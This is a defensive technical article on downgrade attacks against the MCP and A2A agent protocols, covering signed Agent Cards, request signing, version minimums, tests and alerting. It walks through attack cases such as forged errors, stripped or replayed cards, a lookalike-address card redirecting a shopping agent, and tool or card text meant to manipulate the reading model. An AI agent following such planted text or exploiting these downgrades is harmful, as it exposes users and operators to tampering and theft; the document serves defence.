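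Zheng and Zhang used a more formal method. They extracted rules from the protocols' documents, including 37 for MCP, and turned them into models in TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes state. A program then searched every state each model could reach for violations of security principles, and recorded the steps that led to them. They found 33 violations across five protocols and eleven principles. When they combined protocols, 20 of the 21 properties they checked failed. They also ran 42 tests to check whether the violations occurred in real software, but are withholding some of the findings while they report them to the developers.

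None of the paper's eleven principles covers version negotiation. The closest is that a protocol should choose the most restrictive behaviour after an error, which MCP's fallback arguably does not do. But the paper's MCP rule under that principle concerns the 401 error for a missing login. The paper also cites the 2024-11-05 version of MCP, which had no modern mode to fall back from. Its models had only two or three agents, so a property that held in them might fail in a larger system.

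The method could be applied to downgrades, since the models already include an attacker who can change messages on the network. Someone could add a forged error and a missing reply to a model of the current MCP and check whether two programs that both support the modern version can end up using a legacy one.

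## Authenticating the negotiation between agents

In authenticated negotiation, a cryptographic check covers both the offers and the outcome, so both sides can detect tampering. TLS 1.3 does this for its own handshake, but its signature doesn't cover the A2A or MCP version that two agents choose afterwards. Neither A2A nor MCP has a check that covers its whole negotiation. A2A comes closer because an operator can sign the Agent Card, which protects the agent's offer.

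### What the check has to cover

| What to protect | Where A2A carries it | Where MCP carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions the server offers | Agent Card | `server/discover` result or error -32022 |
| Versions the client supports | Not sent | Not sent |
| Version chosen | `A2A-Version` header | Request header and `_meta` |
| Extensions | Agent Card and `A2A-Extensions` header | Capabilities, in `_meta` and the `server/discover` result |
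| Identity of the two sides | TLS certificate, card signature, client's login | TLS certificate, client's login |

The server never receives a list of the other versions the client supports, so only the client can check that the two agreed on the right one. To do this, the client needs an authentic copy of the server's offer.

An agent also has to know who made the offer it receives. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the payment protocol AP2, describes an attacker who answers a shopping agent's discovery request before the real shop does. The attacker's agent card gives the AP2 extension an address with the digit 1 in place of a letter l. If the shopping agent compares addresses loosely, it accepts the card and connects to the attacker's endpoint, which supports only AP2 0.1. The purchase then lacks the protection against replayed payments that version 0.2 added. The downgrade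 happens before anyone signs a payment document, so the later signature checks still pass.

An exact comparison would have exposed the altered address. Authenticating the card would have shown that it didn't come from the shop.

### When TLS is enough

A card signature adds little if the client already knows it wants the agent at invoices.example, fetches the card from that domain over TLS and sends its requests there the same way, and no intermediary decrypts the traffic. An attacker can still block packets, so the client must also not treat a failed connection as a reason to use an older protocol version.

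The client has to check the server's certificate. A2A Protocol only recommends this check, and a client that skips it may have a strongly encrypted connection to an attacker.

A load balancer that decrypts traffic leaves no gap if the agent's operator runs it and protects it as carefully as the agent itself, because the client can then treat the two as one endpoint. A gap appears when another organisation or a less protected machine handles the card or the requests. A signature can close the gap for the card because it stays valid through registries and caches, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents.

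### How A2A signs an Agent Card

The signer first converts the card to its canonical form, the standard way of writing the JSON that A2A 1.0 introduced. Take this shortened card:

```
{
  "name": "Invoice checker",
  "description": "",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://invoices.example/rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://invoices.example/rpc",
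      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] }
}
```

The signer then works through these steps:

1. It removes fields that only hold a default value, such as the empty `extensions` list. The empty `description` stays because A2A requires that field, and `streaming` stays because the operator set it explicitly.
2. It leaves out the `signatures` field, since a signature can't cover itself.
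3. It applies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which sorts the fields of each object by name, removes unnecessary spaces and fixes how to write numbers and text.

The result is a single line:

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Invoice checker","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://invoices.example/rpc"},{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"0.3","url":"https://invoices.example/rpc"}]}
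```

The signer also writes a short header in the JSON Web Signature format. It names the algorithm (`alg`) and the key (`kid`), and can give an address from which to download the public key (`jku`):

```
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"card-2026","jku":"https://invoices.example/keys.json"}
```

The signature is then

signature = Sign(sk, B(header) ‖ "." ‖ B(canonical card))

where sk is the operator's private key and B is base64url, a way of writing bytes as plain text. The operator adds the encoded header and the signature to the card's `signatures` field. To verify the card, a client finds the public key, repeats the three steps on the card it received, and checks the signature against the result. RFC 8785 doesn't remove default values, so a program that relies on it alone and skips step 1 can reject a perfectly good card.

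A2A 1.0 is exact about the format but leaves most of the policy to operators and clients:

| Step | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Sign the card | Optional |
| Convert a card to canonical form before signing it | Required |
| Name the algorithm and the key in the header | Required |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Download keys over HTTPS | Recommended |
| Keep a store of trusted keys | Optional |
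| Refuse expired or revoked keys | Required |
| Give the card an expiry date or an issue number | Not defined |

According to *A2ABreak* (2026), trust in everything that follows depends solely on the agent's card, which the agent writes about itself and may not sign.

### Deciding whether to trust the key

An attacker can generate a new key pair, edit the card, set `jku` to an address that returns the attacker's public key, and sign the card with the matching private key. A client that accepts any key it finds at `jku` will verify the forged card. Downloading the key over HTTPS doesn't help, because the attacker can get a valid certificate for their own domain.

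The safest option is to get the key in advance, for example when two companies sign a contract, and ignore `jku` altogether. AG2's sample verifier works this way. Adapted to the invoice agent, it would be:

```
verifier = create_signature_verifier(
    lambda kid, jku: INVOICE_AGENT_KEY, ["ES256"])
```

The function receives whatever `kid` and `jku` the card contains but always returns the same stored key.

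A client that deals with many agents may prefer to accept a `jku` only on the agent's own domain, which is where Ghumare's sample code puts it. The client can then detect changes a registry has made to the card, as long as it learned the domain from somewhere other than the card. This doesn't protect against someone who has broken into the agent's web server, since they can replace both the card and the published key.

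*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that clients also need to decide which algorithms to allow and what to do when an operator revokes a key. Even a key from the right source gives no protection if anyone can look up its private half and sign with it. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a checking tool, describes a test for one such case, cards that use a sample key from a published standard.

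### Four attempts to force version 0.3

Suppose a client supports A2A 1.0 and 0.3, and the invoice agent's signed card lists both. Undisturbed, they would use 1.0, so the client must refuse a session at 0.3. A client that follows this policy can check it in a few lines:

```
MINE = {(1, 0), (0, 3)}

def check(card_versions, version_in_use):
    if version_in_use != max(MINE & card_versions):
        raise DowngradeError
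```

`card_versions` should include only versions that the card offers over a binding the client supports. Otherwise the client would require a version it can't use.

This check, like the one in QUIC, compares the outcome with an authenticated list. It stops some attacks that don't alter the card. A forged `VersionNotSupportedError` or a blocked port might make the client try 0.3, but the signed card still lists 1.0, so the client gives up instead of using 0.3. However, the client also gives up when the agent's 1.0 service is really down.

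The result of four other interferences depends on how the client treats signatures:

| Interference | Client checks a signature if there is one | Client requires a signature from a trusted key | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker deletes the 1.0 entry | Caught | Caught | Nothing |
| Attacker deletes the 1.0 entry and the signature | Missed | Caught | Nothing |
| Attacker serves an old card that lists only 0.3 | Missed | Missed | An expiry date and an increasing issue number |
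| Attacker removes the `A2A-Version` header | Missed | Missed | Signed requests, which the server must require |

Deleting the 1.0 entry from the signed card changes the card's canonical form, so the signature no longer matches. Moving the 0.3 entry to the top also breaks the signature, because RFC 8785 sorts the fields of an object but preserves the order of lists. AG2 advises developers to treat a failed check as a hard stop, since retrying won't fix a misconfigured or forged card.

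An attacker can remove the signature from an agent's card. Unsigned cards are valid in A2A, so a client that checks signatures only when they are present accepts the stripped card. In Lumar's tool, the suggested fix for a malformed signature is to sign the card properly or delete the field. In AG2, setting a verifier makes signatures mandatory for every agent that the configuration covers, to prevent this attack. The rule also applies to cards from a registry or disk and to the extended card that a client fetches after logging in. AG2 has a separate message for a missing signature, but uses one message for an altered card, an unknown key and a forbidden algorithm.

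A client that also has to work with agents that don't sign could keep a list of those that do. It could add an agent the first time it sees a valid signature, but an attacker present at first contact could strip the signature and keep the agent off the list. HSTS has the same weakness at first contact.

An attacker can replay an old card. For example, the operator may have added 1.0 in October, but the attacker kept a copy of the September card, which lists only 0.3. The old card's signature is genuine, so the client works out that 0.3 is the expected version and `check` passes. Under A2A 1.0, the client has no way to tell that the card is out of date, and no rule stops it from accepting a card with a lower `version` than the last one.

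The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates securely, solves this by giving its signed files an expiry date and a version number that only increases. An A2A operator could put both in an extension entry, which the card's signature would cover:

```
"extensions": [
  { "uri": "https://invoices.example/card-freshness/v1",
    "params": { "issue": 42, "expires": "2026-12-12T00:00:00Z" } }
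]
```

This extension is hypothetical, and it would work only with clients programmed to require it. A client that has seen issue 42 refuses issue 41. A new client has no earlier issue to compare it with, so an attacker can still give it issue 41 until that card expires. Shorter expiry periods reduce this risk, but the operator has to sign a new card each time one expires, even if nothing has changed. That means keeping the signing key where an automated process can use it, whereas AG2 recommends keeping it out of the program that serves the card. The Update Framework handles this by using one key for short-lived files and keeping more important keys offline.

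In A2A currently, an operator can invalidate old cards by retiring the signing key whenever the card gains a new version. Clients must refuse revoked keys, but they first have to learn of the revocation. During an ordinary key change, an operator may sign each card with both the old and new keys so that no client loses access, but old cards stay valid throughout that overlap.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of threats to agents, recommends timestamps and one-time values to prevent replay attacks. One-time values suit live messages, but not a card that many clients download and store. An IETF draft proposes a card format that requires whoever presents the card to prove they hold a matching key. This would block an attacker who has only a copy of the card, but it would also block an honest registry that doesn't have the key.

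A gateway can delete the `A2A-Version` header from a 1.0 request and translate the body to the 0.3 format, so that the server applies the 0.3 rules. Verifying the agent card's signature doesn't reveal the change because the signature doesn't cover requests. The client's own check also passes because the client did send a 1.0 request.

To detect the change, the client can sign the request using HTTP Message Signatures, which RFC 9421 defines:

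```
POST /rpc HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example
A2A-Version: 1.0
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(hash of the body):
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "a2a-version" "content-digest");created=1796428800;keyid="buyer-7"
Signature: sig1=:(signature):
```

`Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, and the signature also covers that list. If the gateway deletes the version header, the server can't reproduce the signed text and rejects the request. If the client uses extensions, it should add `a2a-extensions` to the list. The server must require a signature that covers the version, or the gateway could delete both signature headers along with the version header. The server also needs the client's public key in advance, and should refuse requests that are old or that it has already received.

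The server can sign its response in the same way and include the version from the request. The client then has proof of which version the server received. A2A 1.0 requires neither signature, so both sides would have to agree separately to use them.

### What MCP offers

MCP has no equivalent of a signed Agent Card, since `server/discover` results are unsigned. In the MCP specification's example, the result is marked "public" and may be cached for an hour, so many clients could receive a copy they cannot verify. The result should also include the server's name and software version, but the specification warns clients not to rely on these for security decisions because they are self-reported.

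MCP may get a Server Card, similar to an Agent Card, that would let a client see which versions a server supports before connecting. Tiwari (2026), in *MCP Server Cards*, reports that the proposal was still open in September, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)* describes the work as only for prototyping and feedback. Serra (2026), in *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, proposes a separate discovery file with an optional signature. As with A2A, the signature would help a client only if the client required it.

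Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, goes further and proposes a signed transcript for MCP. This is an individual's draft, not a standard. After the `initialize` exchange, both sides compute

h = SHA-256(C(client's parameters) ‖ C(server's result))

where C is the RFC 8785 canonical form. The parameters and the result include the protocol versions and capabilities. Each side signs h with its long-term key and sends the signature to the other. If an attacker has changed the client's version, the hashes differ and the two disconnect.

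The draft has two weaknesses as a defence for current MCP. It signs the `initialize` exchange, which modern versions no longer have. It also begins with each side announcing support in an `mcps` capability, which an attacker can delete from both messages. Each side then concludes that the other lacks support, and they never exchange the signatures that would have exposed the deletion. The client is protected only if its minimum trust level makes it disconnect when `mcps` is missing.

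Sharif also proposes signing each message separately, which fits modern MCP better. Every modern request already contains its version, capabilities and extensions, so one signature over the body would cover all three. The server would also have to sign its reply, including any error that lists the versions it supports, and tie the reply to the request.

### MCP's plans for identity

The August 2026 roadmap for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes agent identity a priority for the next six to twelve months, though it presents this as current thinking, not a firm commitment. MCP's login process is designed for a person to approve access in a browser, but according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky, more and more callers are agents running in the cloud on behalf of someone who isn't there. Many existing servers work around this with API keys that someone has pasted in or long-lived tokens.

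The roadmap's main proposals are:

- **Proof of possession (DPoP).** A client proves that it holds the private key to which its access token belongs.
- **Workload Identity Federation.** An agent running in the cloud logs in with the identity it already has there.
- **Enterprise authorisation and token exchange.** These would let an agent act for a user, or pass narrower permissions to another agent.

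DPoP is the closest to a signed request. An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. With DPoP, the client must also sign a short proof for each request, which a thief without the private key can't do, as IETF's *OAuth DPoP* (2023) explains. A proof for an MCP call might contain:

```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://tools.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "jti": "k83-fq2",
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
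}
```

A DPoP proof covers the HTTP method, the address, the time, a one-time identifier and the token's hash. It doesn't cover the MCP version, the capabilities or the message body, so a compromised gateway could change all three and forward the proof unaltered. DPoP would stop the gateway from reusing a stolen token in its own requests, but it wouldn't authenticate the negotiation.

Developers can already use DPoP with MCP. *Implement a secure MCP server using OAuth DPoP and Duende identity provider* (damienbod, 2025) includes working code for a server that requires it. Another IETF draft would instead bind tokens to a client's key through HTTP Message Signatures. These signatures could protect the version header in the same step, but the MCP roadmap doesn't mention them.

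### What a signature can't establish

If an operator signs a card that lists only version 0.3, the signature shows that the operator made this offer, not that version 0.3 is safe. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) similarly points out that the text of a correctly signed card can still exaggerate what the agent does or contain instructions meant to manipulate the model that reads it. A client therefore needs its own rules about which versions and agents to accept, even when the signature is valid.

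Signatures also conflict with gateways that change versions for good reasons. Suppose a company puts a gateway in front of an old agent so that 1.0 clients can use it. The agent's signed card lists 0.3, but the gateway has to publish a card with version 1.0 and its own address, and the agent's signature isn't valid for that card. The gateway also has to change the version header on each request, which invalidates the client's signature. The gateway usually signs both the card and the requests with its own key. The client then knows that the gateway offers 1.0, but not that the connection between the gateway and the agent uses 0.3. End-to-end signatures can still work for data the gateway has no reason to change, such as a payment mandate.

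A smaller version of this problem can arise inside a single server. AG2 lets developers modify a card for each request, and re-signs the modified card so that the signature still matches. If a developer supplies an already signed card that AG2 would have to change, the server refuses to start.

Finally, the check must not depend on the option the two sides are negotiating. Logjam succeeded because the key protecting the handshake came from the weak method the attacker had forced. A card's signing key avoids this problem because it exists before the negotiation begins, but a client can reintroduce the problem in at least two ways.

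A verifier is vulnerable if it lets the card choose the algorithm. An attacker could write HS256, a MAC algorithm rather than a public-key signature algorithm, in the signature's header. A careless verifier would then use the operator's public key as the MAC's secret key. The attacker also knows the public key, so they can compute a MAC that passes. AG2 prevents this by accepting only algorithms from a list that the developer sets.

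A2A 0.3 had no standard form of the Agent Card to sign, so a developer might also decide to verify 1.0 cards but accept 0.3 cards unsigned. An attacker could then avoid the check by serving a card in the 0.3 format. A client that supports both versions needs to require a valid signature before it uses the card's list of versions.

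## Setting a minimum version, testing it and retiring old versions

MCP servers don't sign their lists of versions, and A2A agents don't have to sign their cards. A client can still refuse any version older than a minimum its operator set in advance. This requires no keys or cooperation from the other side, but the operator has to know which servers can meet the minimum.

### What to pin

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client with a minimum version of 2025-11-25 accepts that version or 2026-07-28 but refuses 2025-03-26. An exact pin allows only one version. For now, a pin and a minimum at 2026-07-28 give the same result because MCP has no newer version. The next version is planned for 30 March 2027, with others to follow every six months. A client with a minimum can move to 2027-03-30 once its software supports it, while a pinned client stays on 2026-07-28 until someone edits the setting.

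Developers also pin software versions, but for a different purpose. Before the July release, the Model Context Protocol project advised developers whose libraries use the Python SDK to require `mcp>=1.27,<2`, so that version 2 wouldn't surprise their users. But version 1 of the SDK predates the modern protocol, so this requirement also keeps those users on a legacy version of the protocol. Pinning the release on a server prevents the rollback to an old build that worried Anbiaee and colleagues, but it doesn't prevent a protocol downgrade.

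A client can also pin tool definitions by storing a hash of each tool's name, description and arguments when a person approves the tool, and stopping if the server later sends a different definition. This catches a server that adds "and send a copy to this address" to a tool's description, but it can miss a downgrade because a tool can have the same definition in every protocol version.

### The settings and what a refusal looks like

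In the TypeScript SDK, a developer can set an exact pin or a minimum:

```ts
// Only 2026-07-28
new Client(INFO, {
  versionNegotiation: { mode: { pin: '2026-07-28' } }
});

// A minimum of 2026-07-28
new Client(INFO, {
  versionNegotiation: { mode: 'auto' },
  supportedProtocolVersions: ['2026-07-28']
});
```

On its own, `auto` allows fallback to a legacy version. The second client can't fall back because its list contains no legacy version. The developer can add newer versions to the list later. Model Context Protocol notes that the SDK doesn't check a pin against the list, so a client with both follows the pin.

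| Software | Setting | What a refusal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript client | Either of the settings above | `connect()` fails with `ERA_NEGOTIATION_FAILED` |
| C# client | `ProtocolVersion = "2026-07-28"` | Client throws an `McpException` |
| Python client | `mode="2026-07-28"` | No check on connecting, so any error comes from the first request |
| TypeScript server | `legacy: 'reject'` | Client gets status 400, error -32022 and the list of accepted versions |
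| Python MCP server | None | Server never refuses a legacy client for its version |
| A2A Python server | Leave `enable_v0_3_compat` off | 0.3 client fails when it reads the card |

If the client has pinned a protocol version, the TypeScript error includes the explanation "the server did not offer pinned protocol version 2026-07-28". According to Model Context Protocol, the same error code also covers some ordinary faults, such as a 5xx reply, so it doesn't always mean the server is old.

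The C# SDK has no separate setting for a minimum version. Model Context Protocol describes `ProtocolVersion` as both the requested version and the minimum, but the client requests exactly that version, so in practice the setting pins the client to one version.

A Python client pinned to one protocol version sends no negotiation traffic, according to Model Context Protocol. An attacker therefore has no probe to interfere with. But a legacy server that doesn't require `initialize` might run the client's tool call before anyone notices the version mismatch, so the operator should test each server beforehand.

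According to Model Context Protocol's *Support legacy clients*, a TypeScript server set to `legacy: 'reject'` replies to a legacy notification (a message that expects no answer) with status 202, "accepted", and then discards it. A tester could mistake this reply for support of legacy clients, so the test should use a full `initialize` request instead. The Ruby server's `protocol_version` setting fixes only the version that `initialize` negotiates and doesn't enforce a minimum.

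Model Context Protocol's *Serving legacy clients* confirms that the Python server has no way to turn off legacy versions. An operator who wants to refuse them needs a gateway that rejects any request whose version header is missing or too old, and the Agentic AI Foundation has published a sample rule for this. The gateway should return error -32022 with the accepted versions, because an empty 400 would make other clients fall back. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway has a `supportedVersions` list for this purpose. According to *How AgentCore Gateway supports the MCP 2026-07-28 spec*, the gateway treats a request without the header as 2025-03-26, so leaving that version off the list should block those requests too.

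In A2A's Python SDK, each set of routes has its own compatibility switch, so a server that offers both JSON-RPC and REST has two switches to check. The sample server that the A2A project recommends as a starting point has 0.3 compatibility turned on, so servers copied from it also start with it on.

A minimum version on the server stops a malicious client from choosing old code, and one on the client stops a malicious server from forcing a downgrade by claiming to support only old versions. If both parties are honest, a minimum on either side stops an attacker from causing a fallback by forging an error. If a gateway can translate between versions, both sides need a minimum, because each negotiates only with the gateway.

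### A fleet of 200 servers

Suppose a company's agents use 200 MCP servers. Of these, 170 support both modern and legacy versions, and 30 support only legacy ones. The company could apply one of three policies to its clients:

| Policy | Servers the agents can use | Servers with which an agent might use a legacy version |
|---|---|---|
| Pin every client to 2026-07-28 | 170 | 0 |
| Allow automatic fallback | 200 | 200 |
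| Set a minimum for each server | 200 | 30 |

The global pin cuts off 30 working servers. Automatic fallback keeps them connected but leaves all 200 open to a downgrade. An attacker at a gateway could use a forged error to push 170 of them from a modern version to a legacy one, and the other 30 from 2025-11-25 to something older. If each server has its own minimum version, only the 30 still use a legacy version, and setting their minimum to 2025-11-25 should prevent a downgrade to anything older.

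The third policy needs a record of what each server supports:

```
{
  "https://tools.example/flights/mcp": {
    "minimum": "2026-07-28"
  },
  "https://tools.example/archive/mcp": {
    "minimum": "2025-11-25",
    "owner": "records team",
    "review": "2027-03-31"
  }
}
```

The two servers share a host but have separate entries, so the old archive server doesn't hold back the flight server. The client's code can then build its list of versions from the record:

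```ts
const VERSIONS = ['2026-07-28', '2025-11-25'];

function clientFor(url: string) {
  const entry = RECORD[url];
  if (!entry) throw new Error(`No minimum version for ${url}`);
  return new Client(INFO, {
    versionNegotiation: { mode: 'auto' },
    supportedProtocolVersions:
      VERSIONS.filter(v => v >= entry.minimum)
  });
}
```

The comparison works because MCP's version names are dates written with the year first. For the flight server, the list contains only 2026-07-28. For the archive server, it contains both versions, so the client will start using the modern one as soon as the server supports it. But the archive server stays vulnerable to a downgrade until someone raises its minimum.

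### Where the record comes from

In Model Context Protocol, the suggested sources for what a client already knows about a server are a registry entry or the result of an earlier connection. An earlier connection is a weak source for the client's first record of a server, because an attacker who interferes with it can make the client record the server as "legacy" and accept legacy versions from then on. An attacker at first contact can defeat HSTS in much the same way.

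If the same company runs the server, the deployment configuration is a better source because it shows the installed release and the versions it accepts. For an outside server, the operator can ask the provider or write the version into the contract. An A2A client can use a signed card if it already has the right key. If a probe is the only option, the operator should run it from a machine that connects directly to the server rather than through the production gateway.

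A program can add modern entries automatically, because a false one causes an error that somebody will notice. A false legacy entry causes no error, so a person should confirm each legacy entry with the server's owner.

The same rule applies to later changes. Software can raise a minimum by itself, but only a person should be able to lower it, and clients should not be allowed to edit the record. The SDK's sample code for caching results, by contrast, keeps each result for 24 hours, then probes again and stores whatever it finds. That is fine for saving time, but if an operator used the cache as the record, an attacker would have a new chance every day to replace "modern" with "legacy".

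### Testing the settings

A TypeScript test can replace the network with its own `fetch` function. This one answers every request with an empty 400 and checks that the client doesn't try the legacy handshake:

```ts
const sent: string[] = [];
const forged = async (_url: any, init?: any) => {
  if (init?.body) sent.push(JSON.parse(init.body).method);
  return new Response(null, { status: 400 });
};

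const client = clientFor(FLIGHTS);
const transport = new StreamableHTTPClientTransport(
  new URL(FLIGHTS), { fetch: forged });

await assert.rejects(client.connect(transport));
assert.ok(!sent.includes('initialize'));
```

The table lists a fuller set of tests. The minimum version on both sides is 2026-07-28 for MCP and 1.0 for A2A, and the A2A client requires signed cards.

| Interference | Expected result | Sign of a problem |
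|---|---|---|
| None | Client connects with the newest version | Any error |
| Unrecognised or empty 400 in reply to the first MCP request | Client reports an error | Client sends `initialize` |
| No reply to the first MCP request | Client reports an error after its time limit | Client sends `initialize` |
| Error -32022 with a version list shortened to 2025-11-25 | Client reports an error | Client sends `initialize` |
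| MCP request without its version header | Server or gateway returns an error | The tool runs |
| A2A request without its version header | Server returns `VersionNotSupportedError` | Server processes the request |
| Agent Card without a signature | Client refuses the card | Client sends the agent a message |
| Agent Card past its signed expiry date | Client refuses the card and fetches a new one | Client chooses a version from the old card |

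The undisturbed test matters because a client that can't connect to anything would pass most of the other tests. For the silence test, the tester should hold the reply for more than five seconds and then release it, since that delay makes a C# client with default settings fall back. A2A doesn't define an expiry date for cards, so the last test applies only if the operator has added one. Otherwise, the tester can use a card signed with a revoked key, which clients must also refuse.

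The 30 legacy servers need one more test. If the reply to `initialize` offers 2025-03-26, a client with a minimum of 2025-11-25 should disconnect.

Testers can do a quick manual check with the MCP Inspector, a debugging client whose `modern` mode never falls back. The default mode is `legacy`, according to Model Context Protocol, so a tester who doesn't change it won't test the modern version. Operators should repeat all these tests after each SDK upgrade, because the fallback rules have already changed between drafts.

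### What to log and when to alert

For each connection, the client should log the server, its minimum, the version agreed, the version used last time and the cause of any fallback. It should also log the active extensions, the login method and whether it verified the card's signature, since an attacker can weaken those without changing the version. An entry might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:02Z",
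  "server": "https://tools.example/archive/mcp",
  "minimum": "2025-11-25",
  "previous": "2026-07-28",
  "agreed": "2025-11-25",
  "cause": "400 with an empty body",
  "route": "gateway-3"
}
```

This entry should trigger an immediate alert. The archive server had moved to the modern version, but nobody had raised its minimum, so the client accepted a legacy version again. A known peer dropping to an older version is the clearest sign of a downgrade attack that a client can get, but it can also have an innocent cause. The person on call should therefore ask the records team whether they reinstalled an old release. If they didn't, gateway-3 should be checked next, especially if other servers behind it dropped to older versions at the same time.

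Over HTTP, the operator of a server that supports both versions should also look for a successful `server/discover` followed by `initialize` from the same client. The response to `server/discover` probably arrived late, got lost or was altered in transit. An `initialize` request without an earlier `server/discover` is normal, because TypeScript clients start with `initialize` by default.

Log analysis can easily miss a downgrade because a fallback begins with a probe that contains modern metadata. Model Context Protocol therefore warns against treating that metadata as proof of a modern connection. A tool that classified each connection by its first request would count every downgraded connection as modern.

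Operators should also get an alert when someone lowers a minimum, when a client refuses a server that used to meet the client's minimum, and when an agent stops signing its card. A new server that has only used a legacy version can be listed in a weekly report instead.

### Retiring old versions

Under Model Context Protocol's *Spec feature lifecycle and deprecation*, a feature must stay deprecated for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated before the maintainers can remove it in a later release. They can shorten the wait to 90 days if the feature has a vulnerability with a published advisory or known attacks, and there is no fix that would let them keep the feature.

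MCP deprecated roots, sampling and logging on 28 July 2026. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date, but features can only be removed in a new release, and the first one planned after that date is on 28 September 2027. The old HTTP+SSE transport could be removed sooner, in the March 2027 release, because it was deprecated before MCP's deprecation policy took effect and so got only three more months. Model Context Protocol instead promised "a year-long offramp" in its July release post, so operators who still use the transport should plan for March.

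None of this sets an end date for legacy versions as a whole. According to the Model Context Protocol change log, the July revision removed the `initialize` handshake without deprecating it first. SDKs may keep supporting it, and the policy doesn't specify how long they must. Microsoft says the C# SDK still supports older versions so that an upgrade doesn't force everyone to switch at once. At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, large implementers called indefinite support for past versions "corrosive tech debt". Until the SDKs have a limit, each operator has to choose its own date for ending support.

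To choose a minimum version, the operator needs to know which clients still use the old versions. MCP has no shared usage data, so operators must collect their own. They should count clients rather than requests, because one busy legacy client can make more requests than twenty quiet ones. The count should last longer than the longest gap between jobs, since an agent that prepares quarterly accounts may connect only four times a year. In the TypeScript SDK, the function that creates each server instance receives the value `modern` or `legacy`, which makes it a convenient place to count.

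Waiting for old sessions to expire doesn't work on a Python server. A legacy session ends after 30 idle minutes by default, but the idle timer doesn't run while a stream is open, and SDK clients keep one open for as long as they stay connected. If the owners of the last clients don't answer messages, the operator can announce a one-hour shutdown of the legacy version and see who reports a failure.

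Cloudflare's *Migrate to MCP SDK v2* recommends a temporary "legacy lane" for servers that still depend on sessions. The operator runs it beside the new route, moves clients across and then closes it. A lane with its own address can also have its own credentials. For example, the modern server could be at `/mcp` and the old one at `/mcp-2025`, each accepting only tokens issued for it. A token stolen from the old server then wouldn't work on the new one, and a modern client that an attacker redirects to the old address couldn't log in. This avoids the credential sharing that DROWN exploited. The operator can also give the old tokens fewer permissions, such as read-only access.

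An A2A operator should first remove the 0.3 entries from the card, then wait for stored copies of the card to expire, and only then turn off compatibility on every route. Turning it off earlier would break clients that still hold the old card.

### The case against strict pinning

A minimum version can turn a small problem into an outage. Suppose the flight team upgrades its server, finds a bug and reinstalls last month's release, which supports only legacy protocol versions. Agents would keep working if they could fall back automatically, but with a minimum they all lose the flight tool until someone changes the record. A partly upgraded cluster would cause intermittent failures, so an operator should raise the minimum only after upgrading every machine.

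Exact pins also become outdated. If a 2027 version fixes a security flaw, a client pinned to 2026-07-28 keeps the flaw, just as if an attacker had downgraded it. When servers stop supporting 2026-07-28, the client stops working. With two releases a year, somebody has to review every pin twice a year. An old minimum does less harm because it still lets the client use a newer version.

HTTP Public Key Pinning is the best-known example of the risk in having clients remember a security requirement. It let a website tell browsers which public keys to accept for that site over the following weeks or months. An operator who lost those keys, or pinned the wrong ones, locked out returning visitors and couldn't fix their browsers before the pins expired. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could do the same on purpose. Few sites used it, and Chrome and Firefox removed it.

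Most of those problems don't apply to a company that sets minimum versions for its own agents. It can't lose a version number the way it can lose a key, and it can correct a mistake by editing the record. A vendor that builds a minimum into a desktop application has more reason to worry, because a mistake affects every customer until they install an update. The vendor could let each customer's administrator override the minimum for a single server.

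An attacker who can forge errors could cause an outage and wait for a tired engineer to override the minimum version with a lower one. The engineer should therefore confirm the server's version with its owner, not by probing it through the same gateway. The override should cover only that server and end automatically after a few hours.

Where TLS already prevents a downgrade, setting a minimum version adds little but carries the same risk of an outage. An operator with limited time should start with servers behind gateways, servers that other organisations run, and tools that can spend money or delete data.
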